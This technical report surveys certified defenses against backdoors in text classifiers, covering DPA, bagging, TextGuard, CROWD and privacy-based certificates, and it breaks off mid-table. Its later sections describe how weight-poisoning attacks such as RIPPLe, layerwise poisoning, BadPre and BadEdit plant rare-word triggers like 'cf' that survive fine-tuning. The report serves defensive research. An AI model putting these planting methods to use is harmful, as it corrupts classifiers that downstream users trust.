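# Certified defenses against backdoors planted in a text classifier's weights

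## Backdoors in text classifiers and what a certificate promises

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, for example to filter abuse and spam or to sort reviews into positive and negative. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature such as a word or sentence structure that an attacker chose in advance. On all other text, the classifier works as its owner expects. A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that a stated kind of attack cannot succeed. Researchers have such proofs for attackers who tamper with training samples. Attackers who tamper with the classifier's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its output, are harder to defend against, because those proofs hold only if the defender trained the classifier.

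Suppose a news site uses a filter to sort comments into "abusive" and "acceptable", and an attacker has made it accept any comment containing the string "cf". Readers take the string for a typo, and ordinary commenters almost never write it, so the moderators have no reason to notice. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted similar backdoors in classifiers for sentiment, toxicity and spam, using "cf" as one of five triggers. In one example, adding "cf" to a scornful film review raised the model's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%. They chose rare strings because a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor on unrelated texts, where someone would notice, and further training would probably overwrite the backdoor. A trigger can also be a sentence structure, such as an opening clause of the form "When it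 comes to this film", as Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023) describe in *TextGuard*.

Two figures describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without a trigger, that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's target label. In text classification, researchers often count only the inputs that did not already belong to the target class, and call the result the label flip rate (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*). In the sentiment experiments of Kurita and colleagues, the untampered model had a clean accuracy of 92.9% and a flip rate of 4.2%, which is its ordinary error on those sentences. One of the poisoned models had a flip rate of 100% but a clean accuracy of 93.1%, so an owner who compared the two on a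 normal test set would have picked the poisoned one.

That is by design. Cheng and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a search for the weights θ that minimize a sum of two terms:

Σ L(f(x; θ), y) + Σ L(f(x ⊕ τ; θ), y_t)

Here L is the loss, a penalty for wrong answers. The first sum is over clean samples x with their true labels y, and the second is over samples with the trigger τ added, all given the target label y_t. The first sum keeps clean accuracy high, so accuracy on a test set without triggers doesn't reveal the backdoor.

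### Two threat models

A threat model lists what the attacker can do and what stays in the defender's hands. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, supply the standard terms. Their document is the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. In data poisoning, the adversary inserts or modifies training samples. In model poisoning, the adversary controls the model and its parameters. For a backdoor in a text classifier the division of control looks like this:

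| | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | Attacker alters some of them | Attacker |
| Training code and settings | Defender | Attacker |
| Random seed used in training | Defender | Attacker |
| Final weights | Defender, as the output of the training | Attacker, apart from any further training by the defender |
| Texts submitted after deployment | Attacker can add the trigger | Attacker can add the trigger |
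| Code and random numbers used for prediction | Defender | Defender |

The columns differ in who ran the training. If an attacker trains a model on poisoned samples and then uploads it, the attack is model poisoning, even though the samples planted the backdoor, because the defender took no part in the training. A company that downloads this model and trains it further on its own clean comments still faces model poisoning, since the attacker acted first.

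The last row is an assumption that can fail. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the source code, including the random number generator, as a separate attacker capability. If the supplier of the weights also ships the prediction code and the defender runs it without reading it, the attacker also controls what is in that row, and any proof that relies on properly generated random numbers no longer holds.

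In this report, "model poisoning" means only the manipulation of a model before the defender receives it. The term is also used in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server, and a malicious client can send a doctored update. Most published model poisoning attacks target federated learning, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The defender in that setting runs the server and receives honest updates alongside the bad ones, an advantage that someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have.

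Backdoors in weights are a concern mainly because few defenders can afford to train a model from scratch. Instead, they download a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights, and fine-tune it by training it a little further on their own labeled texts. Kurita and colleagues point out that an attacker could pose as a mirror for a standard set of weights or offer weights supposedly tailored to a special field. The largest public collection of checkpoints is on Hugging Face, where *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1.86 million models and arranged them in family trees that link parent models to the models derived from them. A backdoor near the root of such a tree may reach every model below it if it survives the fine-tuning.

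In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 Hugging Face models between June 2020 and August 2025. Among models created in the last year of that period, those from unaffiliated users drew 33.8% of downloads, more than the models of any single country. They also found a growing layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, compress or repackage other people's models, each of whom can edit the weights. The share of downloads going to models with available training data, which outsiders need to repeat the training and compare the results, fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

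Automated software repeatedly downloads old models without using them, so Longpre and colleagues counted one download per user per day and ranked models only by downloads within a year of their creation. By that measure, the base, uncased version of BERT, a language model from Google, took 2.9% of downloads over the whole period, and no other model had a larger share. Kurita and colleagues poisoned this same version. But because of the one-year rule, the figure reflects BERT's early popularity, and the number of BERT classifiers now in use is unknown.

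Downloads also measure exposure rather than attacks. The real-world poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. In all three, attackers fed bad samples to a system that kept learning, and nobody edited weights. The reasons to take model poisoning seriously are therefore that many people run weights they did not produce and that attacks work in the laboratory. NIST's taxonomy still lists robustness to model poisoning in the supply chain as a critical open problem.

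### What a certificate states

Most defenses against backdoors are empirical, meaning that their designers run known attacks and report that the success rate falls. Such a test shows only that those specific attacks failed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe this weakness in defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Stronger attacks later broke many of those defenses that had passed such tests.

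Backdoor defenses for text have the same problem. Pei and colleagues tested five empirical defenses on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, against an attacker who poisons only samples that already carry the target label. The attack success rate stayed above 90% under all five defenses and was 17.54% under their own method, TextGuard. The TextGuard figure is also a measurement against one attack, separate from the proof that comes with the method.

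A certificate is a proof, sometimes with a stated error probability, that a property holds against every attack in a defined class. Its worth depends on the answers to four questions.

- For which inputs does it hold? Most certificates cover one text at a time, and a method may certify one comment and decline the next.
- Against which attackers? The class might be everyone who inserts up to two words, or everyone who alters up to a hundred training samples. The defender does not need to know which words or which samples.
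- Compared with what? The proof may compare the classifier's label with its own label for a slightly different text, or with the label of some other classifier.
- With what error probability? Some proofs are exact. Others depend on random sampling and can fail by bad luck.

A complete certificate for the comment filter could read: "Inserting any one or two words anywhere in this comment does not change the label the filter returns. The chance that this claim is false is at most 0.1%." The certificate's radius, the largest change it covers, is two words, so it gives no protection against a three-word trigger.

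A refusal to certify does not necessarily mean that a successful attack exists within the radius. Methods that scale to large models are conservative, in the terminology of Cohen and colleagues, and may decline to certify even when no such attack exists.

Researchers rate a whole method by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and certifies against attacks of a stated size, called the radius. If a filter labels 900 of 1,000 test comments correctly and 600 of those also have a certificate for two inserted words, its certified accuracy at radius two is 60%. An attacker limited to two inserted words cannot push accuracy on that test set below 60%, sampling error aside. Certified accuracy means little without its radius, because it falls as the radius grows. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs where the radius measures the total change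 to the pixels, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3.

### Stability and clean agreement

A certificate compares the classifier's output with some reference, and the choice of reference matters most once an attacker has changed the weights. This section names two possible references for convenience, but the names are not established terms. Let f(x) be the label that the deployed classifier gives to text x, and let d(x, x′) be the number of word edits between texts x and x′.

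The stability guarantee at x with radius r means that the deployed classifier f gives the same label to x and to every text x′ within the edit limit, so f(x′) = f(x) whenever d(x, x′) ≤ r.

The clean-agreement guarantee is that f(x) = f*(x) for every text x in a stated set, where f(x) is the label the deployed classifier gives and f* is the classifier that would have resulted without the attacker's interference.

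Stability helps defend against triggers. Suppose a backdoored filter labels an abusive comment acceptable because it contains "cf". Deleting "cf", a single edit, changes the label to abusive. The filter is therefore not stable at this comment for any radius that includes one deletion, so a sound method cannot issue a certificate. The defender can then, for example, send the comment to a moderator without knowing what the trigger was.

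But a filter can be stable and still give the wrong label. Even without a trigger, an attacker could edit the weights so that the filter labels abuse aimed at one religious group "acceptable", whatever else the comment contains. Inserting or deleting two words in such a comment doesn't change the label, so the stability guarantee holds. An untampered filter would have labelled these comments "abusive", so clean agreement fails on all of them. A stability certificate for these comments is valid, but it doesn't protect the group they target.

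Clean agreement does not imply stability either. An untampered classifier agrees with itself on every text, but a few well-chosen edits can often change its answer, as research on adversarial examples shows.

The two guarantees also differ in what a defender needs to state them. Stability involves only the classifier at hand, but clean agreement also requires the defender to define f*. Under data poisoning, the defender can easily define f* as what their own training procedure would have produced, with the same seed, from the samples before the attacker changed them. Someone who has downloaded a checkpoint has no such procedure to refer to, and may not even know what data the model was trained on.

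### Noise, votes and a confidence bound

Many certificates come from randomized smoothing. The defender builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the majority vote. If two inputs are close together, their noisy copies largely overlap, so their vote shares must be similar. A class that leads by a wide margin at one input therefore still leads at the other.

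Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how far the lead carries when the input is a list of numbers, such as pixel values, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let class A win a share p of the votes at x, with p above one half, and let there be only two classes. Now shift the input by some amount δ. Of all classifiers that give A the share p at x, the worst one for the defender separates the classes by a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, A's share at the shifted input is

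Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone, because the worst-case classifier really does switch its answer just beyond it.

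The derivation uses only the underlying classifier's vote share, so it holds whether the network was carefully trained or sabotaged. This is why smoothing matters for model poisoning. However, the certificate guarantees only that a label is stable, not that it is correct. The certified radius grows without limit as the vote share approaches 100%, so a filter that labels every comment acceptable would have the largest radius.

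Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts as pixel values can, so smoothing for text needs another kind of noise, such as random deletion, and another calculation of the radius. Noise can also be added to the training data or the weights, and the certificate then covers changes made there. All of these methods combine noise, a vote, and a bound on how much the vote can shift.

For a neural network, the true vote share p can only be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) summarizes the usual procedure, which draws two samples. The first, a small one, picks the leading class. The second, drawn independently, gives a lower bound on that class's true share using the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard one for proportions. The certificate uses this bound in place of p. Two samples are needed because a class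 that leads in one sample may owe its lead partly to luck, and a bound computed from the same votes would be too high. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that the procedure abstains if the bound is too low to settle the winner.

The defender chooses the error probability α in advance. If all n votes in the second sample agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n). For α = 0.001, this is about 93.3% with 100 votes and 99.3% with 1,000. In the Gaussian example with σ = 0.5, these bounds give radii of 0.75 and 1.23, so a larger radius requires more runs of the classifier for every text. The error probability applies to each text separately. A site that runs the procedure on a million comments at α = 0.001 could issue up to a thousand false certificates on average.

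## How certificates against poisoned training data work

A defender who trains a text classifier on samples from strangers controls everything except the samples. The defender can therefore arrange the training so that each altered sample, or each trigger word, influences only a small part of the finished classifier. Counting how many parts an attacker would have to influence to change an answer then proves that the answer will withstand any attack that influences fewer.

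### Splitting the training samples

In Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, the defender divides the training set into separate shards, trains one classifier on each shard and returns the majority vote. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend the approach to generated text and restate the condition behind it. If the winning label has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, an attacker who changes up to k samples cannot alter the result as long as

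V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Each sample is in one shard, so inserting or removing k samples affects at most k classifiers. The proof assumes that a single bad sample gives the attacker full control of that classifier's vote. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, so the attacker can narrow it by at most 2k. If the winner led by 2k + 1 votes, it stays one vote ahead. A replaced sample counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the old and new versions may fall into different shards.

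The argument works in both directions because the clean and poisoned ensembles differ in at most k votes. The defender can therefore count the votes of the classifier they have, without knowing whether anyone tampered with the data. DPA thus provides a clean-agreement guarantee for this text, meaning that its prediction matches that of the ensemble trained on the unaltered samples.

It does not provide stability, because it compares two classifiers on the same text and does not cover edited versions of that text. PECAN, which Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published in 2023, adds stability. It uses a separate verification method to check whether each shard's classifier would keep its answer under small changes to the input, and treats every vote that fails the check as if the attacker controlled it.

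Attackers usually want one particular wrong label, and forcing it can take more poison than causing any wrong label. Ghitu and Wicker compute this larger amount. Suppose nine classifiers vote on a comment and five choose "abusive", three "spam" and one "acceptable". An attacker can tie "spam" with "abusive" by corrupting one classifier, but must corrupt two to get "acceptable" even into a three-way tie.

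Bagging is an older technique for building ensembles, which Jia, Cao and Gong turned into a certified defense. As Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe it, the defender repeatedly draws a small random bag of training samples, trains a classifier on each bag and takes the vote. If m of the n training samples are poisoned and each bag holds b samples drawn with replacement, a bag escapes all the poison with probability

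(1 − m/n)^b

The proof assumes that the attacker controls the vote of every bag that contains a poisoned sample. In SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences with 6,920 training samples, about 82% of bags are clean if each bag holds 20 samples and 1% of the samples are poisoned. With 10% poisoned, only 12% of bags are clean, so the attacker may control most of the votes and no certificate is possible.

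In both DPA and bagging, smaller pieces of training data let the defense tolerate more poison, but a classifier trained on a small piece learns little. Pei and colleagues give the example of HSOL, a collection of 5,823 training texts for detecting offensive language. One percent of HSOL is about 58 texts, so DPA needs more than 116 shards to withstand that much poisoning. With 200 shards, each classifier trains on about 29 texts, and the winning label needs at least 159 of the 200 votes.

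### Splitting the words

TextGuard (Pei et al.) avoids this dilemma by splitting each text instead of the collection of texts. An attacker might poison thousands of samples, but the trigger has to be the same few words in all of them. The method has four steps.

1. A hash function, which turns any word into a fixed but random-looking number, assigns each word to one of m groups. The word "cf" lands in the same group in every text, wherever it stands.
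2. The defender cuts each training text into m fragments, one per group, and gives every fragment the label of the whole text. Within a fragment, the words go into a fixed order, such as their order in BERT's vocabulary.
3. The defender trains one classifier on the fragments of each group, with a random seed chosen in advance.
4. A new text goes through the same division. Each classifier labels the fragment for its own group, and the majority decides.

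If the trigger consists of k different words, at most k groups contain any part of it, however often the attacker repeats it, because each word belongs to a single group. In all other groups, the training fragments are the same as they would have been without the trigger. Training on the same fragments with the same seed produces the same classifier, which then receives the same fragment of the new text, so its vote cannot change. Sorting the words also undoes any rearrangement of the sentence, so the proof also covers triggers that consist of a sentence structure.

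The attacker therefore controls at most k votes, and the margin condition follows as it does for DPA. Let M_y be the number of votes for the winning label y and M_c the number for another label c. The label is safe if

k ≤ ½ · (M_y − max over c ≠ y of (M_c + t_c))

where t_c is 1 if a tie between y and c would go to c, and 0 otherwise.

If nine groups vote 7 to 2 to label a comment "abusive", an attacker with two trigger words can change two votes, but the label still wins 5 to 4. A third trigger word can make the vote 4 to 5 and change the label. Even a unanimous vote of nine groups certifies against at most four trigger words, because a fifth could leave the original label with four votes against five. In general, m groups can certify against at most (m − 1)/2 trigger words, rounded down.

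The theorem compares the deployed classifier's prediction on a text with the trigger to a reference classifier's prediction on the same text without it. What this guarantees depends on the reference classifier. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to samples that already carry the target label, so the reference is the classifier that the original data would have produced. The guarantee is then that the trigger has no effect and that the prediction is the same as it would be without the poisoning.

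In a mixed-label attack, the attacker takes samples from any class and relabels them as the target class. The reference training set lacks the trigger but keeps the false labels, so the reference classifier can be inaccurate. On HSOL texts outside the target class and without any trigger, TextGuard with seven groups was 76.09% accurate when 10% of the training samples were poisoned and 38.97% accurate when 30% were. Pei and colleagues picked the mislabeled samples at random, so their certified figures for mixed-label attacks do not bound the damage from an attacker who chooses which labels to falsify.

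The proof also assumes that the attacker can insert trigger words and reorder the text, but not delete or replace other words. It therefore doesn't cover attacks that paraphrase whole sentences.

### What TextGuard certifies in practice

Pei and colleagues compared certified accuracy on SST-2, HSOL and AG's News, a collection of news items on four topics. All classifiers started from BERT. The table gives the results for a one-word trigger in a mixed-label attack, with each method at its best setting.

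| Method | Poisoned share | SST-2 | HSOL | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 1% | 0% | 12.40% | 0% |
| Bagging | 1% | 0% | 5.23% | 0% |
| TextGuard | 1% | 39.04% | 62.32% | 75.89% |
| DPA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bagging | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TextGuard | 10% | 36.18% | 60.06% | 74.98% |

The comparison favors TextGuard somewhat, because DPA and bagging cover arbitrary changes to the poisoned samples, including false labels, while TextGuard's figures take the false labels as given. But the broader guarantee is of little use if it covers almost no texts. TextGuard also needed less computation. Its best setting used three classifiers, while DPA needed 200 or 3,000. Training and prediction on AG's News took about 18 minutes, compared with roughly seven hours for DPA.

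Longer triggers are much harder to certify. On HSOL with seven groups and 10% poisoned samples, certified accuracy was 56.20% for one trigger word, 32.21% for two and 12.32% for three. Even these figures are a large improvement over an undefended classifier, whose accuracy fell from 96.94% to 0.08% with a single trigger word. Certified accuracy drops steeply because HSOL texts average 14 words, so seven groups leave about two words per fragment, often too few to tell whether a text is offensive. AG's News texts average 38 words, which probably helps to explain the better results there.

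Some of these figures come from a refinement called joint certification. The per-text condition assumes the attacker can corrupt a different set of groups for each text, but a real trigger always hashes to the same groups. Pei and colleagues therefore compute the worst accuracy on the whole test set for every possible choice of k groups and report the lowest value. With seven groups and two trigger words, there are only 21 choices. In the clean-label setting on HSOL, this raised certified accuracy for two trigger words from 33.25% to 40.02%. However, the joint figure only bounds accuracy over a test set, so a moderator cannot use it to identify which individual comments are safe.

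TextGuard's 17.54% attack success rate on SST-2 comes from a modified version that has no proof. Under all five empirical defenses, the rate stayed above 90%. In the modified version, each classifier receives the whole test text in its original order, and the defender separates into groups only the training words that look like possible triggers. A trigger in the test text therefore reaches every classifier, so the counting argument no longer applies. The attack inserted the sentence "I watch this 3D movie", and a certificate based on nine groups could not cover a five-word trigger anyway.

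The comparison was also favorable to TextGuard. When a mixed-label attack on SST-2 used single rare words as triggers, it succeeded 15.68% of the time against TextGuard, and two of the other defenses came within half a percentage point of that rate. On AG's News, the same two did slightly better than TextGuard.

The modification matters a great deal against triggers outside the certified range. In a mixed-label attack on HSOL with the same inserted sentence, the modified defense held the attack success rate to 10.39%. The rate rose to 78.34% when Pei and colleagues went back to giving each classifier only its own sorted fragment, which is the design that makes the proof possible.

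### Noise over the whole training set

Randomized smoothing is another way to limit an attacker's influence. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) took the first step in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. According to the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020), they treated the entire training procedure as the function to be smoothed. The defender adds random noise to the data, trains a classifier, records its answer, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. A small change to the training set has little effect on the majority vote, for the same reason that slightly altering an input has little effect on an ordinary smoothed classifier. Wang and colleagues concluded that such a certificate is possible in theory but that existing smoothing methods had "limited effectiveness" against backdoors.

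RAB, by Weber and colleagues, developed the idea for images, using Gaussian noise, and analyzed how tight the resulting bound is. Its weakness is that the radius measures the total change to the training set. If the attacker shifts each of m images by a distance s, the total distance is s√m. With noise level σ and a vote share p of 99%, the Gaussian radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is 2.33σ. Covering 100 poisoned images with s = 1 requires a noise level of at least 4.3, and more if the test image contains a trigger. Rose and Oprea used noise levels around 0.5 in their experiments on handwritten digits, and point out that the noise RAB would need for larger amounts of poison destroys the classifier's accuracy.

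BagFlip (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with noise. Most poisoned samples never enter a given bag, and randomly flipping feature values and labels reduces the influence of the few that do. Flipping feature values at test time as well extends the certificate to the trigger in the input.

Gaussian noise has a more basic problem with text. A defender could add it to word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model), but Pei and colleagues note that the certificate would not cover an attacker who inserts whole words.

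### CROWD and its word substitutions

*CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) adapts training-set smoothing to text by using word substitutions as noise. The method lists synonyms with similar embeddings for each word, then replaces words at random, with probabilities that depend on the similarity scores. The defender trains on the altered texts and smooths the predictions in the same way.

The central theorem is a general statement about noise. Imagine a statistician who receives a training set and a test text after the noise, and has to judge whether the attacker had put in a trigger beforehand. Let E(α) be the lowest achievable chance of missing the trigger for a statistician who raises a false alarm with probability α. Let P_a be a lower bound on the winning label's vote share and P_b an upper bound on the runner-up's. The trigger cannot change the label if

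E(1 − P_a) + E(P_b) > 1

Without a trigger there is nothing to detect, so E(α) = 1 − α and the condition reduces to P_a > P_b. As the trigger becomes easier to detect through the noise, both terms shrink and P_a has to exceed P_b by a larger margin.

The theorem is valid, but with this noise it cannot certify any text against an inserted word. Swapping synonyms never changes the number of words in a text, so a text with "cf" inserted is still one word longer after the noise, and the statistician can always tell it from the original. Both terms are then zero, and the condition fails for every possible vote. The theorem could certify texts against triggers that replace words with listed synonyms.

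Sun and colleagues nevertheless report certified accuracy for attacks that insert words. On SST-2 with 10% poisoned samples, they report 88.58% against inserted meaningless strings. They also report figures for inserted sentences and for paraphrases that change syntax or style, but they derive no radius for any of these attacks. Because their condition fails for insertions, those figures are best read as measurements against particular attacks.

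The measured results are good. The attack success rate for the inserted strings was 6.14%, compared with 18.75% for the best of the four empirical defenses. Another result is unclear. With 10% of samples poisoned, the article's table lists 82.89% for CROWD and 76.03% for SAFER, an earlier synonym-based method, but its text reverses the two figures.

TextGuard is therefore the only one of these methods with a proof that covers trigger words inserted into both the training and the test texts. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) presents a later certificate for language models that adds noise to the test text and concentrates it where a search suggests there may be a trigger.

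### Certificates from 2026

Two frameworks from 2026 each cover both altered training data and altered test inputs in a single proof. Their published experiments use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but no text.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) builds on a concept from privacy research. A random procedure M is differentially private if swapping a dataset X for a neighboring dataset X′, for example one with a sample added or removed, barely changes the probability of any outcome B:

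P(M(X) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X′) ∈ B) + δ

Differential privacy was designed to stop an observer from learning whether a person's data was used in training. It also gives an attacker who contributes a few samples little influence on the result. Smaller values of its parameters, ε and δ, mean stronger privacy. DP-SGD, a standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy, uses a random batch of samples at each step, caps each sample's influence on the update and adds Gaussian noise.

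The certificate covers an attacker who adds or removes up to R training samples and also shifts the test image by a limited distance. Its main contribution is a numerical method for combining the limits from training and prediction without losing much precision. A combination with DPA shows the principle. Suppose the defender picks one of N shard classifiers at random and adds noise to the test input. The R altered samples affect at most R of the N classifiers. If δ_b(ε) is the limit for the test noise alone, the limit for the combined procedure is

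R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε)

The first term is the chance of picking an affected classifier, and the second covers the test noise when the classifier picked is unaffected. The main drawback of the DP-SGD version is that the defender must train many models to estimate the votes.

Rose and Oprea use f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. Their certificate has separate limits on the number of poisoned samples, the change to each sample's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The defender first calculates how far an attacker within these limits can move the distribution of noisy training sets and test inputs. The defender then solves a small optimization problem to check whether any vote shares within that distance would put the runner-up ahead.

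The simplest measure of the distance between two distributions is total variation, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If the attacker can move the distribution by at most τ, no label's vote share can change by more than τ, so a lead of more than 2τ is safe. For example, suppose each bag holds 50 samples from a training set that is 1% poisoned, and the test image has no trigger. Under plain bagging, τ is the chance that a bag contains any poison, about 0.395, so the winning label needs a lead of more than 79 percentage points. If the attacker can shift each poisoned image by a distance of at most 1 and the defender adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, τ falls to about 0.285 and the required lead falls to about 57 points. Other f-divergences give tighter limits.

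The combination clearly helps in the experiments. One test involved telling ones from sevens, with a trigger in both training and test images. RAB had no useful certified accuracy once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned, while Rose and Oprea still had a certified accuracy above 45% with 2% poisoned. But the gain depends on the attacker making small changes. In a test on the full set of digits without triggers, the advantage over plain bagging almost disappeared when the attacker could shift each image by a distance of 2. Rose and Oprea's method also requires training 10,000 classifiers for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

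DP-SGD can also train text classifiers, so the part of these proofs that covers training could apply to them. The part that covers prediction would need noise designed for words, because inserting a word is not a small numerical change to the input.

Both frameworks require a special training procedure. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) instead targets standard training. Its certificate is sound and complete, so here a negative result does mean that a successful attack exists within the stated limits.

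### Shares and counts of poisoned samples

Researchers often state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data, which can make a certificate look stronger than it is, because even a tiny percentage may be enough to plant a backdoor. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number hardly grew with model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. An attacker's budget is therefore better stated as a number of documents.

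In DPA, the number of poisoned samples to be tolerated determines how many shards the defender needs. Tolerating 250 inserted samples requires a lead of 501 votes, so the defender needs at least 501 shards, and with exactly 501 the vote must be unanimous. On SST-2, that leaves about 14 sentences per shard, too few to train a useful classifier. AG's News has 108,000 training texts, or about 215 per shard, which is better, but a unanimous vote of 501 classifiers would still be rare. If the number of samples an attacker needs doesn't grow with the dataset, larger datasets favor the defender, because each shard gets more data while the required number of shards stays the same.

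The figure of 250 poisoned samples comes from language models trained from scratch to generate text, and planting a backdoor while fine-tuning a small classifier may take more or fewer. The number matters least for TextGuard, because its certified radius is measured in trigger words. In a clean-label attack, TextGuard's certified accuracy is the same whether the attacker poisons ten samples or a third of the data.

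The finding matters more for the pretrained model the defender starts from. Language models such as BERT learn from large text collections before anyone fine-tunes them, and a few hundred documents planted in those collections could affect a defender's classifier. None of these certificates covers such poisoning, because it happens before the defender's own training begins.

### The premises these proofs share

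All of these proofs assume that the defender runs the training. In TextGuard, the defender must divide the texts, fix the seed and train each classifier separately. The smoothing methods require fresh, properly generated noise in every training run. Sun and colleagues state that the defender has full control of the training process. The proofs therefore don't apply to a finished classifier from someone else, because the defender has no shards, groups or noisy copies to count.

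The starting weights must also be free of tampering. Pei and colleagues fine-tuned every TextGuard classifier from the same BERT checkpoint. Their theorem does not restrict what that checkpoint contains, because the reference classifier starts from it too. If someone has tampered with the checkpoint, the change affects the reference as well as every classifier in the vote, so agreement with the reference no longer means agreement with an untampered classifier.

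Finally, the certificate holds only if the corruption stays within a bound that the defender chooses in advance, measured in trigger words, training samples or distance. The defender cannot tell from the votes whether the attacker stayed within it. An attacker who edits a checkpoint changes no training samples, so a limit on samples does not restrict that attack.

Pei and colleagues restrict their proof to data poisoning. They acknowledge that attacks on the model itself have become more important with the rise of large models, and they leave certified defenses against such attacks to future work.

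## What changes when the attacker edits the weights

An attacker who tampers with a checkpoint finishes the attack before the defender starts training. The defender can download the checkpoint, fine-tune it on clean comments, follow every step of a method such as DPA, and still end up with a filter that accepts any comment containing "cf".

### Ways to plant a backdoor in a checkpoint

*Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes weight poisoning, where the attacker manipulates the training algorithm or the model's updates, from model editing, where the attacker makes targeted changes to a finished model. Either way, the defender receives the same kind of file, and the attacker's main problem is that the victim's fine-tuning may overwrite the backdoor.

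In 2020, Kurita and colleagues developed RIPPLe, an attack meant to keep a backdoor working after the victim fine-tunes the model. While training the backdoor into the checkpoint, the attacker penalizes weights where a step of clean fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning then does it little harm. The attacker doesn't need the victim's data. When Kurita and colleagues used IMDb film reviews in place of the victim's dataset, SST-2, the flip rate after the victim's fine-tuning was 99.8%.

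An attacker can also change the embeddings of the trigger words. Fine-tuning barely alters the embedding of a word that never occurs in the fine-tuning texts, so if the attacker makes a rare word's embedding resemble those of words like "great", the change will probably last. Combined with RIPPLe, this also worked for ordinary names. When the triggers were the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, the flip rate was 100% and clean accuracy was 92%. A company could use such a checkpoint to get every review that mentions it classified as positive.

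*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that trains the lower layers of BERT to react to the trigger too, because fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers, closest to the output. Some of the triggers need two words together, such as "cf" and "bb", and the attack trains the model to ignore either word alone. A defender who tests each word in a vocabulary of 30,000 on its own would miss these triggers, and there are about 450 million pairs to test.

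All of these attackers knew the victim's task or a similar one. BadPre, from 2021, is task-agnostic, and in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, He, Yin and colleagues class it as using no data from the victim's task. An attacker who doesn't know the labels cannot tie the trigger to one of them, but can make the trigger distort the model's internal representation of a text. The victim's fine-tuning then determines which label the classifier outputs. A single backdoored checkpoint can therefore affect classifiers for many different tasks.

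*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) plants a backdoor without retraining the model. It treats certain layers of a language model as a memory that links patterns in the text to outputs, and calculates a change to a few of those layers that links the trigger to the target label. The attack needed only 15 samples and their altered copies. Editing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, took two minutes and changed about 2% of the parameters. With a few examples in the prompt, clean accuracy on SST-2 was 86.08%, compared with 86.12% before the edit, and scores on an unrelated question-answering test barely changed.

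### What survives the victim's fine-tuning

The table gives attack success rates on SST-2. BERT cannot classify reviews until someone fine-tunes it, so the experiments measure the attack on BERT only after fine-tuning. GPT2-XL and GPT-J can classify from a prompt alone, so their success rates can be compared before and after fine-tuning. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights.

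| Attack | Model | Victim's fine-tuning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLe | BERT | All weights, learning rate 0.00002 | – | 100% |
| RIPPLe with changed embeddings | BERT | All weights, learning rate 0.00005, small batches | – | 63.1% |
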